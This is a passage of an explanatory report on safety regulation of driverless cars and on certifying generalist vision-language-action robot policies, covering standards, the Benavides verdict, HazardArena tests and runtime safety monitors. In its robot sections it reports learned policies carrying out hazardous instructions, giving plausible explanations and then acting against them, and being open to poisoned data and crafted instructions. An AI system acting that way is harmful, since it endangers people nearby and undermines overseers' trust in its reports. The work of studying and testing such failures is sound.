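| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Control of hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | Harm from a system that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for situations the design can't handle, even when nothing is broken | A fixed level of acceptable risk |
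| UL 4600 (2020, revised since) | A complete safety case and an independent assessment of it | A pass mark, a driving test or a required mileage |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | One process for designing, testing and monitoring an automated driving system | The full status of an international standard |

ISO 26262 is a functional safety standard for cars. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability, meaning how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard uses a table to turn these scores into a grade from A to D, but adding them gives the same grade. A total of 7 means A and 10 means D.

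Suppose a steering fault could kill (3), could occur in everyday driving (4) and is easy for nearly any driver to correct (1). The total is 8, or grade B. If the car has no driver, nobody can correct the fault, so the controllability score rises to 3, the total to 10 and the grade to D. The target for random hardware failures tightens from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Removing the driver can therefore make an unchanged component inadequate.

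ISO 21448 deals with the kind of failure that occurred in Tempe. Engineers look for a weakness in the design, such as software that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions, and for conditions that trigger it, such as someone pushing a bicycle across the road. They fix what they find, then use simulation and road tests to look for dangers they haven't thought of. They can stop when the remaining risk meets a criterion the company itself has set. If a deadline is close, relaxing this criterion may be the easiest way to finish.

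To make omissions harder, UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address and requires the company to track evidence from the road that might contradict its claims. An independent assessor reviews the case, but the assessor may work for the company. Koopman wrote the original draft of UL 4600, so he has a stake in the safety-case approach he recommends.

No federal law requires companies to follow any of these standards. Carmakers often write ISO 26262 into supplier contracts, which makes it binding in practice. Lawyers can also cite a standard in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Federal rules don't require companies to follow such standards for driver assistance either. NTSB chair Homendy complained in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that carmakers "create and test to their own standards".

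### Who writes them

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes the draft. Most experts on vehicle standards work for carmakers, suppliers or testing firms, which pay for their time. Countries then comment and vote on the draft. A full international standard normally needs support from two thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

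Consensus in this system means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, even if not everyone agrees. ISO usually allows about three years for a new standard, though complicated ones can take longer. ISO 21448 first appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.

Koopman's company helped draft UL 4600, and a committee then revised it and voted on it. Under American accreditation rules, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. The UL 4600 committee first met in June 2019, and UL published the standard in April 2020.

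Companies that develop automated driving help write its safety standards because few people outside them know how a sensor degrades in sleet or how a planner behaves when two predictions conflict. In 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, published a long paper on safe automated driving. ISO turned it into a technical report the next year, and later replaced that report with ISO/TS 5083.

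The same experts have reason to resist requirements that their own products would fail. Standards committees work by consensus, so a determined objector can often get a requirement weakened to a recommendation. Large companies may also favour paperwork that smaller rivals can't afford. But the lack of numerical limits in ISO 21448 is weak evidence of self-interest, because nobody has a well-supported number that would suit every vehicle and road. Minutes showing that a company had blocked a workable limit would be much stronger evidence.

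### Approval before launch

Governments that require approval in advance differ in what they examine.

| Place | What a company needs | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| California | A DMV permit for each stage, and a separate permit to carry paying passengers | New DMV rules in April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation of the vehicle, and a licensed operator if nobody on board is responsible for it | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
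| Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations | Approval of the vehicle type by a national authority | Vote on a broad regulation scheduled for June 2026 |
| China | National approval of the vehicle and local permission to operate | First two conditionally automated models approved in December 2025 |

Cruise had every California permit it needed when its taxi dragged the pedestrian. At the time, the DMV relied heavily on companies' own statements that they had tested their cars and found them safe. The new rules require a safety case, which gives the department more to examine if it has staff who can evaluate one.

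The permit proved more useful after the crash. NHTSA has to establish that a vehicle has a defect or breaks a standard before it can force a recall, but a state that issues permits can suspend or restrict them and leave the company to show that its cars are safe. California has done this with Cruise and Waymo.

Texas had no comparable system when Aurora and Tesla launched there. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation to operate driverless vehicles commercially. But they qualify mainly by certifying their own vehicles, for instance that a vehicle can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails.

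The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can face criminal charges, as can its managers. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes instead of assigning blame. The government also decided to let small taxi and bus pilots begin without safety drivers from spring 2026, before the full regulatory system was ready. Ministers announced this as a way to attract investment and jobs, so commercial interests influenced the decision at least in part.

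UN vehicle regulations work through mutual recognition, so once one country that applies a regulation approves a type of vehicle, the others generally accept it. One weakness of this approach is that makers can choose which country to ask for approval and usually pay the organisation that tests the vehicle. The United States does not belong to the agreement. A regulation from 2020 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Its proposed successor also covers driverless vehicles. It combines an audit of the company's safety management with a review of its safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use. Even if countries adopted it in June 2026 as planned, it could not take effect until about the start of 2027.

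China's first national approvals were narrow. In December 2025 its industry ministry allowed a Changan model to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. A person must be ready to take over in both cars. Cities grant permission for robotaxis, and typically let companies remove the safety driver in stages. Because Chinese cities also compete to host the industry, the officials who grant permits may want a launch almost as much as the companies do.

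### The Benavides verdict

In the United States, outsiders often first see a company's internal evidence through a lawsuit. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

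In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and rolled out Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

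Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was pending in the Eleventh Circuit when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief on July 9. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, and that the punitive award is excessive.

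The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's one-third share of the compensation, $42.6 million, punitive damages would fall by about $72 million, from $200 million to about $128 million, and Tesla's total would be about $170 million. If it is based on the full compensation of about $129 million, the $200 million award is already within the limit.

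The case is only a partial guide to driverless cars, because Autopilot required McGee to watch the road and the jury put most of the blame on him. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so in an otherwise identical crash the company might owe the full $129 million in compensation, plus any punitive damages.

### Whether damages can change a launch date

Tesla's revenue was about $95 billion in 2025, so the whole verdict equals slightly less than one day's revenue. It could still influence Tesla if it led to many similar verdicts. But the jury decided the case more than six years after the crash, and the appeal has added more than a year. A start-up with 16 months of cash may expect to succeed or close long before it has to pay for a crash today.

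The earlier example of a fleet with about a 3% chance of causing a death each month roughly illustrates the incentive. Launching a month sooner was worth $10 million to that company, which compares with the expected damages as follows.

| Cost to the company of each death | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|
| $12 million (the top estimate of Cruise's settlement with the injured woman) | $0.4 million |
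| $243 million (the Benavides verdict) | $8 million |
| $2 billion (loss of the whole business) | $65 million |

Even if every death led to a verdict as large as the one in Benavides, the company would still gain from launching early. These figures leave out injuries, which are much more common than deaths and would raise the expected cost. But they are also based on the victims winning every case, which does not happen.

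Insurance could make companies pay some of this cost earlier, because premiums are due before anyone is hurt. But the required amounts are small. California requires $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds, less than Cruise paid one injured person. The federal minimum for trucks carrying ordinary freight between states is $750,000, set in the 1980s. Many states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so premiums there don't reflect that risk.

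Insurers can charge a dangerous fleet more only if they can tell that it is dangerous. A new fleet has no record of claims, so insurers face the same statistical problem as regulators. They could ask to see the safety case and refuse cover if it had gaps, which would work much like a private permit. A 2018 British law made it easier for victims to recover their losses. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then claim the money back from the company responsible.

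Some critics think liability already delays safer cars. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) argues that the lawyers who profit from crashes are the biggest obstacle to adopting driverless cars. Trial lawyers have a financial interest, but that doesn't make their objections wrong. If driverless cars prevent most injuries, their makers should face fewer claims per mile than human drivers do, and large awards would mainly burden companies whose cars are less safe.

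### The argument over prior approval

Companies object first that state laws are inconsistent. By June 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, and a truck on a long route may cross several of those states. Jeff Farrah, who heads an industry association, supports the SELF DRIVE Act because it would provide "clear rules" and let companies expand nationwide. This is a good argument for a single federal rule, but not for letting companies launch without review.

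A stronger objection to requiring approval is the delay. If a car is safer than a human driver, each month spent waiting for a permit may lead to deaths it could have prevented. A developer may also change its software every few weeks. If a regulator had to approve each version, a company that had found a dangerous fault might have to leave it in place while officials reviewed the fix.

A regulator can avoid most of this by approving the method a company uses to test updates, and reviewing the evidence again only when the company expands the operating domain or removes a safeguard. The company could release an urgent repair at once and report it afterwards, but it would need permission before moving onto freeways. This would still slow expansion, the step companies are most likely to rush under commercial pressure.

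NHTSA argued in 2020 that nobody had agreed on how to judge the evidence. The TTD, a federation of transport unions, drew the opposite conclusion from this lack of agreement. In its comments on a voluntary evaluation programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, it argued that weak benchmarks make mandatory standards more urgent. The unions have jobs to protect, but their point holds for basic safeguards that a regulator can already check, such as whether a remote worker can see under a car. It is less convincing for an overall safety score, since a mandatory score based on little evidence could lead regulators to reject safe systems or approve unsafe ones.

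Approval can fail under the same pressure as self-certification. Boeing needed federal approval for the 737 MAX, but the aviation regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees while the company was racing to match a new Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A road safety agency that has lost 30% of its staff would probably have to delegate too. Whoever did the checking would need to be paid whether or not the launch went ahead.

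## Why generalist robot policies are hard to certify

A generalist policy is a single learned model that controls a robot across many tasks and settings, so the same robot might load an air fryer and fold shirts. The methods engineers use to certify factory machines don't fit such a robot well, because they start from a fixed task. Reviewers also have no standard comparable to those for driverless cars, where they can check a car's behaviour against traffic law and compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

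### From camera images to movement

The leading kind of generalist policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. A VLA usually has three parts, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026): a visual encoder that converts each image into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands for the robot. Google's RT-2, an early milestone from 2023, generated movements one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Many newer models generate a short sequence of movements at once, which reduces delay, according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

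*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model with about 5 billion adjustable parameters from the American company Physical Intelligence. When a robot has to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model receives the positions of the robot's joints and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames from the last few seconds. It also receives a short instruction for the current step, such as "open the air fryer". A person can give these instructions, or a second model can give them after a person has coached the robot through the task. An image generator can add pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

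A large shared network processes all of this together. A smaller network then starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one sequence covers one second. The robot switches to a new sequence after only 15 or 25 commands, so the model revises its plan two or three times a second. Because each sequence starts from random numbers, the same images and instruction can lead to slightly different movements.

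Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on demonstrations by people operating many kinds of robot, public robot datasets, videos of people doing tasks, and text and images from the web. It also used attempts by its earlier models, including failures. To keep the model from simply copying the failures, staff scored attempts for quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

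The model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a type of robot arm it had never used for laundry and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts with that arm for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. Results like these explain why companies want to deploy such models, but they measure whether the robot finishes a task and give little information about what happens to people nearby when it doesn't.

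### The conventional chain

To certify a conventional machine, the maker specifies its intended use and lists the hazards. The maker then assigns each hazard a safety function with a required performance level, verifies that the function reaches that level, and freezes the design. If the design changes later, the maker has to revisit every step the change affects.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tried to follow this chain at Siemens with a small humanoid robot. The robot moves one-inch cubes between two stations in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres, and someone could walk in through the one open side. The safety function has to stop the robot when a person breaks a curtain of light beams across the opening, and keep it stopped until an operator resets it.

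Engineers can rate most of this function. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the parts that detect the demand have 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and the safety controller has 5 × 10⁻⁹. Their combined rate is one dangerous failure in about 19,000 years, comfortably within performance level e. The design then cuts the power with two switches, which engineers can also rate. But a walking robot falls over without power, so this one has to stop while its balancing software keeps running. Nobody has a failure rate for that software, and it runs on a computer that is not built for safety functions. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a performance level for the complete function, even though they know the task and the hazard exactly.

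### Where a generalist policy breaks the chain

Generalist policies are hard to certify from the first step, which is defining the robot's intended use. If that use is as broad as "household chores", an engineer can't predict what the robot will hold or who will be in the room. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 covers the workpiece as well as the robot, but a generalist robot's workpiece could be any object its user asks it to handle.

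In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every semantic hazard, meaning one that depends on what things are and what people do with them. Engineers can define a physical hazard as a set of forbidden positions, speeds or forces. But a robot can avoid all of these and still hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or mix bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen.

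A kitchen with 300 kinds of object has 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. An engineer could dismiss most of these in bulk, but some combinations are dangerous only when a child is present or the stove is on.

The usual safety function, a protective stop, is also poorly suited to many of these hazards. It works when the danger is the robot's own movement. But if a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater, the fire may start after the robot has moved to another room, and stopping the robot then would not take the blanket off the heater.

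Verification needs a statement of correct behaviour to check against, and a VLA has none. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average value of

log π(a | o, C)

where a stands for the recorded movements, o for the recent camera images and joint positions, and C for the prompt. In words, the network learns to make the recorded movements as probable as possible in the situations where they occurred. No term in the formula refers to a person's safety. Reading the training data wouldn't fill the gap, because the model can produce movements that nobody demonstrated. When π0.7 folded shirts with the unfamiliar arm, it gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the human demonstrators had often tilted the gripper. This was a sensible adaptation to a larger arm, but an inspector could not have predicted it from the recordings.

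A failure rate per hour is less informative for a robot policy than for a switch. Switches of the same type wear out at different times, so engineers can treat their failures as random. A policy may repeat a mistake whenever the wording of an instruction or the lighting is the same. One household might see the mistake every evening and another never, so their average failure rate would be wrong for both.

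The last step, freezing the design, conflicts with how companies sell these models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service through which customers train a model further on their own data and run it over the internet. The company presents rapid updates to the underlying models as an advantage. Customers already use its models for real work. One runs an unoccupied wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks.

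An update to a conventional controller might change only one function, but further training of a VLA changes parameters that all its tasks share. Training the robot to fold towels better might therefore alter how it handles a knife, so both would need testing. Small differences in training data can matter too. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 became much worse at new tasks. It did much better when they removed a random fifth instead.

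Physical Intelligence has a financial reason to let customers try many uses quickly. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Investors can justify that price only if they expect its models to work across many industries. This motive is an inference from the company's situation, and there is no evidence that it has skipped a safety test.

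### Three million hours and fifty trials

To meet performance level d, a robot must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The zero-failure test for that rate takes about 3 million hours, which is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about four months for a thousand robots.

Makers of conventional safety functions avoid long tests by adding up the known failure rates of the components. Nobody can do the same with the parameters of a neural network, so testers have to measure the whole policy in use.

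Laboratory tests of robots are tiny by comparison. Suppose one reports 48 successes in 50 trials, or 96%. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the success rate p at which a result at least this good would have a 2.5% chance:

1,225 p⁴⁸(1 − p)² + 50 p⁴⁹(1 − p) + p⁵⁰ = 0.025

This gives p = 86.3% as the lower end. The upper end is 99.5%, at which a result this poor or worse would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 13.7%.

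Many failures, such as a dropped towel, are harmless. The table shows how rare dangerous failures would have to be, assuming the robot does 12 five-minute tasks an hour.

| True failure rate | Failures per hour | Share that may be dangerous, to stay below one per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 4% | 0.48 | 1 in 480,000 |
| 13.7% | 1.6 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The 50 trials lasted just over four hours and produced two failures, which is too few to show whether one in ten failures is dangerous or one in 60,000. Even if all 50 trials had succeeded, they would have shown only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

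Updates make the task harder. A developer that released a new model every month would need about 4,200 robots running continuously to collect 3 million hours before the next release, unless it could show that the evidence from the old version still applied.

### Familiar tasks in altered conditions

Researchers can find some weaknesses much faster by repeating a familiar task with something changed. LIBERO-Plus, for example, takes LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and varies features such as object layout, camera position, lighting and the wording of the instruction.

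DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports that NEO-VLA, a 2-billion-parameter model from researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia, succeeded in 95.3% of the original tasks and scored 89.7% on the altered ones. That is a good result for a small model, but it implies that the failure rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10.3%, although the jobs themselves had not changed.

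The NEO-VLA team also tested the model in simulated scenes with randomised conditions. A version trained further on robot movements alone succeeded in 10.7% of those trials and had lost its ability to understand and produce text. When the team mixed general examples of images and text into the training, the success rate rose to 69.4%. A customer who trains a model further for one job could cause similar damage without noticing if the test scenes look like the training scenes.

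Ai and colleagues tested how real robots responded to differently worded instructions. π0.7 and its predecessors all managed simple requests such as "pick up the spoon", but the older models did much worse when asked to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. In another test, the robot was told to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed. The older models tended to repeat the pattern in their training data, while π0.7 followed the instruction much more often.

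Ai and colleagues counted this as a success because the robot did what the user asked. In a home, throwing the dishes away on request might be an expensive mistake. A robot that follows instructions better is more useful, but it is also more likely to carry out a bad instruction.

Tests like these can reveal a weakness, but it is hard to know how well they represent the robot's future work. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which of their test tasks were new to the model, because its training data is so large that related skills may appear under another label. The developer of a driverless truck can specify its route in a safety case, but the maker of a generalist robot can't easily say which tasks are familiar to it, so it is also difficult to write a rule that limits the robot to those tasks.

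### Hazards that lie in meaning

A robot can perform a familiar movement correctly and still cause harm because of what it is holding. To isolate this problem, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and hazardous scenes that require nearly the same movement. For example, a robot might put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other.

A robot that fails to push an object into a power socket may have refused or missed. To help tell which, Chen and colleagues check whether it can do the matching safe task. They also record whether, in the hazardous task, the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, whether the robot reaches the point where harm is imminent, and whether it finishes.

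Researchers trained four models further on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then gave them hazardous instructions that the training had not included. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. After this training, π0, an earlier relative of π0.7, completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of hazardous ones in simulation. It reached the point just before harm in 61% of the hazardous trials, so many of its failures came only at the last step.

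The researchers then ran π0 on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for other dangers. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model and instruction. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot finished the task, before and after extra training to refuse.

| Hazardous task | Safe version, before | Hazardous version, before | Safe version, after | Hazardous version, after |
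|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert an object into a power outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discard a cigarette unsafely | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Throw away valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

The "before" columns come from a model without refusal training. They show that caution doesn't appear automatically as a robot becomes more skilled, but a model may still be able to learn it. To teach refusal, Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the arm approaches the scene and then returns to its resting position. Hazardous completions almost disappeared, and performance on safe tasks stayed about the same on average.

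That is the most encouraging result in the study, though far from proof. The robot completed 2 hazardous tasks in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 1.4%. If users gave a robot one such instruction every 1,000 hours, the observed rate of 0.4% would mean four dangerous failures per million hours, four times the limit in the earlier example. The refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scene as the tests. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look or sound alike, so the robot may still carry out a hazardous task that resembles an ordinary one.

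Robots can also refuse too often. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, notes that overly cautious stops make factory robots less efficient. A buyer can measure the lost efficiency in a week, but the benefit of a correct refusal may not show for years, so a supplier has a commercial reason to make its robots less cautious.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests a model's judgement separately from its movements. It presents situations in text and images, some based on hospital injury reports, and checks whether the model recognises what would be unsafe or undesirable. A model that does badly is a poor candidate for controlling a robot, but a high score is weaker evidence because the robot's movements may not match the model's written answers. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a plausible explanation and then act against it. Chen and colleagues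 found that a separate vision-language model, when asked directly, recognised most of the hazards in their scenes. The images and instructions therefore usually contained the information needed for a refusal, but π0 did not act on it.

Deliberate attacks can cause further failures, and Li and colleagues describe several kinds, including altered images, crafted instructions and poisoned training data.

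### Cars, human workers and surprises

Driverless cars also rely on learned models, and Waymo has built a strong safety record with them. At an average of 20 mph, its 220 million driverless miles would amount to about 11 million hours, well beyond the 3 million in the earlier calculation. Running a fleet for long enough can therefore produce convincing statistical evidence that a learned model is safe.

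However, all of those hours came from one activity, driving, and police records show how often human drivers injure someone. A household robot would divide its time among many activities, few of which have a comparable human benchmark. Passing the 3-million-hour test separately for 100 tasks would take 300 million hours. Some evidence from one task would apply to others because the robot uses the same cameras and grippers, but nobody knows how much. Waymo's trouble with school buses also shows that a system can have an excellent injury record and still break a rule that depends on understanding a scene.

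Another objection is that employers don't verify human workers either. They don't require a care assistant to show 3 million hours without an accident, and they often hire one after a short interview. This is a fair argument against demanding near-perfection from robots while accepting ordinary human error.

A short test reveals more about a person than about a robot. An employer who sees someone hand a toy to a baby can assume that the person would not hand over a knife. The same assumption would have been wrong for π0, a generalist robot policy that completed the safe version of that task in 89% of trials and the dangerous one in 82%. Human mistakes are also largely independent of each other. If one care assistant misunderstands an instruction, the others usually don't, whereas 10,000 robots running the same model may all start to misunderstand it after the same update.

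Supporters can also argue that generalist policies handle surprises better than a fixed program does. A conventional arm may repeat its programmed movement after a part has slipped, while a VLA can detect the part's new position and try again. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian partly because it followed a fixed rule about pulling over in a situation its engineers had not foreseen. A model that took in more of the scene might have stayed where it was.

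A generalist policy could plausibly handle surprises better than a fixed program on tasks close to its training data. Ai and colleagues report that training on imperfect attempts made π0.7 more robust because it had examples of what to do when something goes wrong. But its success rate drops from above 90% to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks, and surprises are by definition unfamiliar. A fixed program may fail more often in such cases, but its failures are easier to predict, and engineers can put a fence around a robot whose movements never change.

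Neither the π0.7 experiments nor HazardArena compares a generalist with a conventional robot, so neither shows which is safer. A useful trial would expose both to the same unexpected events, such as a slipping part or a hand in the workspace, and count dangerous movements instead of finished tasks. A company could run it in a closed cell, where mistakes would damage objects rather than injure people and the hours of operation would still count as evidence.

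## Building a safety case around a policy that cannot be verified

Engineers can avoid verifying a generalist policy by putting a small, simpler protective layer between it and the motors. When the policy proposes a movement, the layer passes it on, changes it or stops the robot. The safety case then rests mainly on this layer, which engineers can analyse much as they would the door switch on a factory cell. The policy may make mistakes, provided the layer catches those that could hurt someone.

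This example safety case covers a one-armed wheeled robot that moves boxes between warehouse racks, in aisles where people also walk. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the robot. The robot and its numbers are fictional, but engineers have built or tested each kind of protection it uses. The top claim is that the robot doesn't seriously injure anyone while it moves boxes of up to 15 kg in the marked aisles. Five narrower claims support that claim.

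| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot never drives faster than 1 m/s or carries more than 15 kg | Tests of a safety controller that is separate from the policy |
| It stops before it reaches a person | Failure rates of the scanner, controller and brakes, plus measured stopping times |
| The arm doesn't hit the racks | Analysis and tests of a runtime monitor |
| The robot stops before a badly gripped box falls | Tests of a failure detector on these boxes |
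| It works only in places and with goods that the company has tested | Location limits, barcode checks and a record of each expansion |

The evidence about speed and stopping can be as strong as for a conventional machine, but evidence about racks and falling boxes may depend on learned models, which would make it much weaker.

### Limits on speed, load and distance

The safety controller reads the wheel speed and applies the brakes above 1 m/s, whatever the policy commands. A wrist sensor weighs each box, and the controller blocks the lift if the box is too heavy, because extra weight lengthens the stop and can tip the robot over.

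A robot starts to tip forwards when it brakes harder than gb/H, where g is 9.8 m/s², H is the height of its centre of mass and b is the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. If the robot holds the box low and close, b might be 0.3 metres and H 0.6 metres, so it can brake at up to 4.9 m/s². If it holds the box high and far forward, b might shrink to 0.15 metres and H rise to 0.9 metres, which lowers the limit to 1.6 m/s². The robot in this example brakes at 1.7 m/s², so the controller must also keep it from driving with the box raised.

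To protect people, the robot has to start braking while they are still far enough away. ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots without fences, adds up how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is at rest, then adds allowances for reach and measurement error:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C + Z

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed of a person walking towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
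| v_r | Speed of the robot | 1 m/s |
| T_r | Time to detect the person and start braking | 0.2 s |
| T_s | Time from the start of braking to rest | 0.6 s |
| B | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.3 m |
| C | How far a hand could get into the zone before the sensors detect it | 0.1 m |
| Z | Error in the measured positions | 0.1 m |

The person covers 1.28 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the robot covers 0.2 metres before it brakes and 0.3 metres while braking. With the allowances, the separation distance is 1.98 metres. A scanner near the floor detects only legs, so the allowance for an outstretched arm would have to be much larger.

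The distance grows quickly with speed, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime. The table assumes the same braking rate throughout.

| Robot speed | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.0 m |

By the same figures, if the robot can see only 1.2 metres past the end of a rack at a blind corner, it has to slow to 0.5 m/s.

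Engineers can rate the reliability of this protection by adding up the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the scanner has 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within performance level d. The policy isn't part of this sum, so the result would hold even if the policy constantly issued commands to drive into people. The best argument for a separate protective layer is that a company can make this claim without 3 million hours of testing, and can update the policy without redoing the analysis.

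### Overriding an unsafe movement

Stopping near every object would make the arm useless, because it works among racks. A runtime monitor can instead correct a movement just enough to prevent a collision, and many monitors do this with a barrier function. The function h gives the remaining safe distance, for example the gap between the gripper and a rack post. It is positive when the arm is safe and zero at contact. The monitor enforces the condition

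ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which the gap changes and α(h) is a speed limit that falls to zero as the gap closes. In words, the gripper may approach the post, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Of all the commands u that meet the condition, the monitor picks the one closest to the policy's command, by minimising ‖u − u_VLA‖².

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind called AEGIS, with α(h) = 10h. The gripper may approach the post at up to 1 m/s from 10 centimetres away, but at only 0.2 m/s from 2 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.3 m/s, the monitor allows it at 10 centimetres and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 2 centimetres. It does not change movement alongside the post. Even if the policy always pushes towards the post, the gap shrinks no faster than h₀e^(−10t) and never reaches zero.

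That proof treats time as continuous, but a computer issues commands in steps. AEGIS runs at 20 steps a second, so the gripper can close at most half of the gap during one command. If a command lasted longer than a tenth of a second, the gripper could hit the post before the next check. Li and colleagues warn that delay can make a correct safety decision useless. In AEGIS the correction itself takes 0.36 milliseconds, but the policy and the cameras add to the delay.

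Hu and colleagues added AEGIS to π0.5, another model from Physical Intelligence, and placed obstacles near the target or in the arm's way. They ran 1,600 simulated attempts with and without AEGIS.

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Preventing collisions also helped the robot finish more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But the robot still collided in 31% of attempts, despite the approach's mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things. It also assumes the system has found the right obstacle and measured its shape correctly. A vision-language model identifies the single most important obstacle, and a second model finds it in the image. Hu and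 colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in perception.

The calculation in AEGIS is easy to check, but the perception behind it is about as hard to verify as the policy. In a warehouse, engineers can avoid much of this problem because the racks don't move, so they can measure them once and give the monitor a fixed map. This makes the claim about racks far stronger, but the map won't include a pallet that someone left in the aisle an hour ago.

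Corrections can also cause new failures. In the long tasks, the monitor sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy then behaved erratically. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes an alternative that applies the barrier condition while the model generates a movement. This might produce smoother corrections, but it would need the same information about obstacles.

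### Training the policy to need fewer corrections

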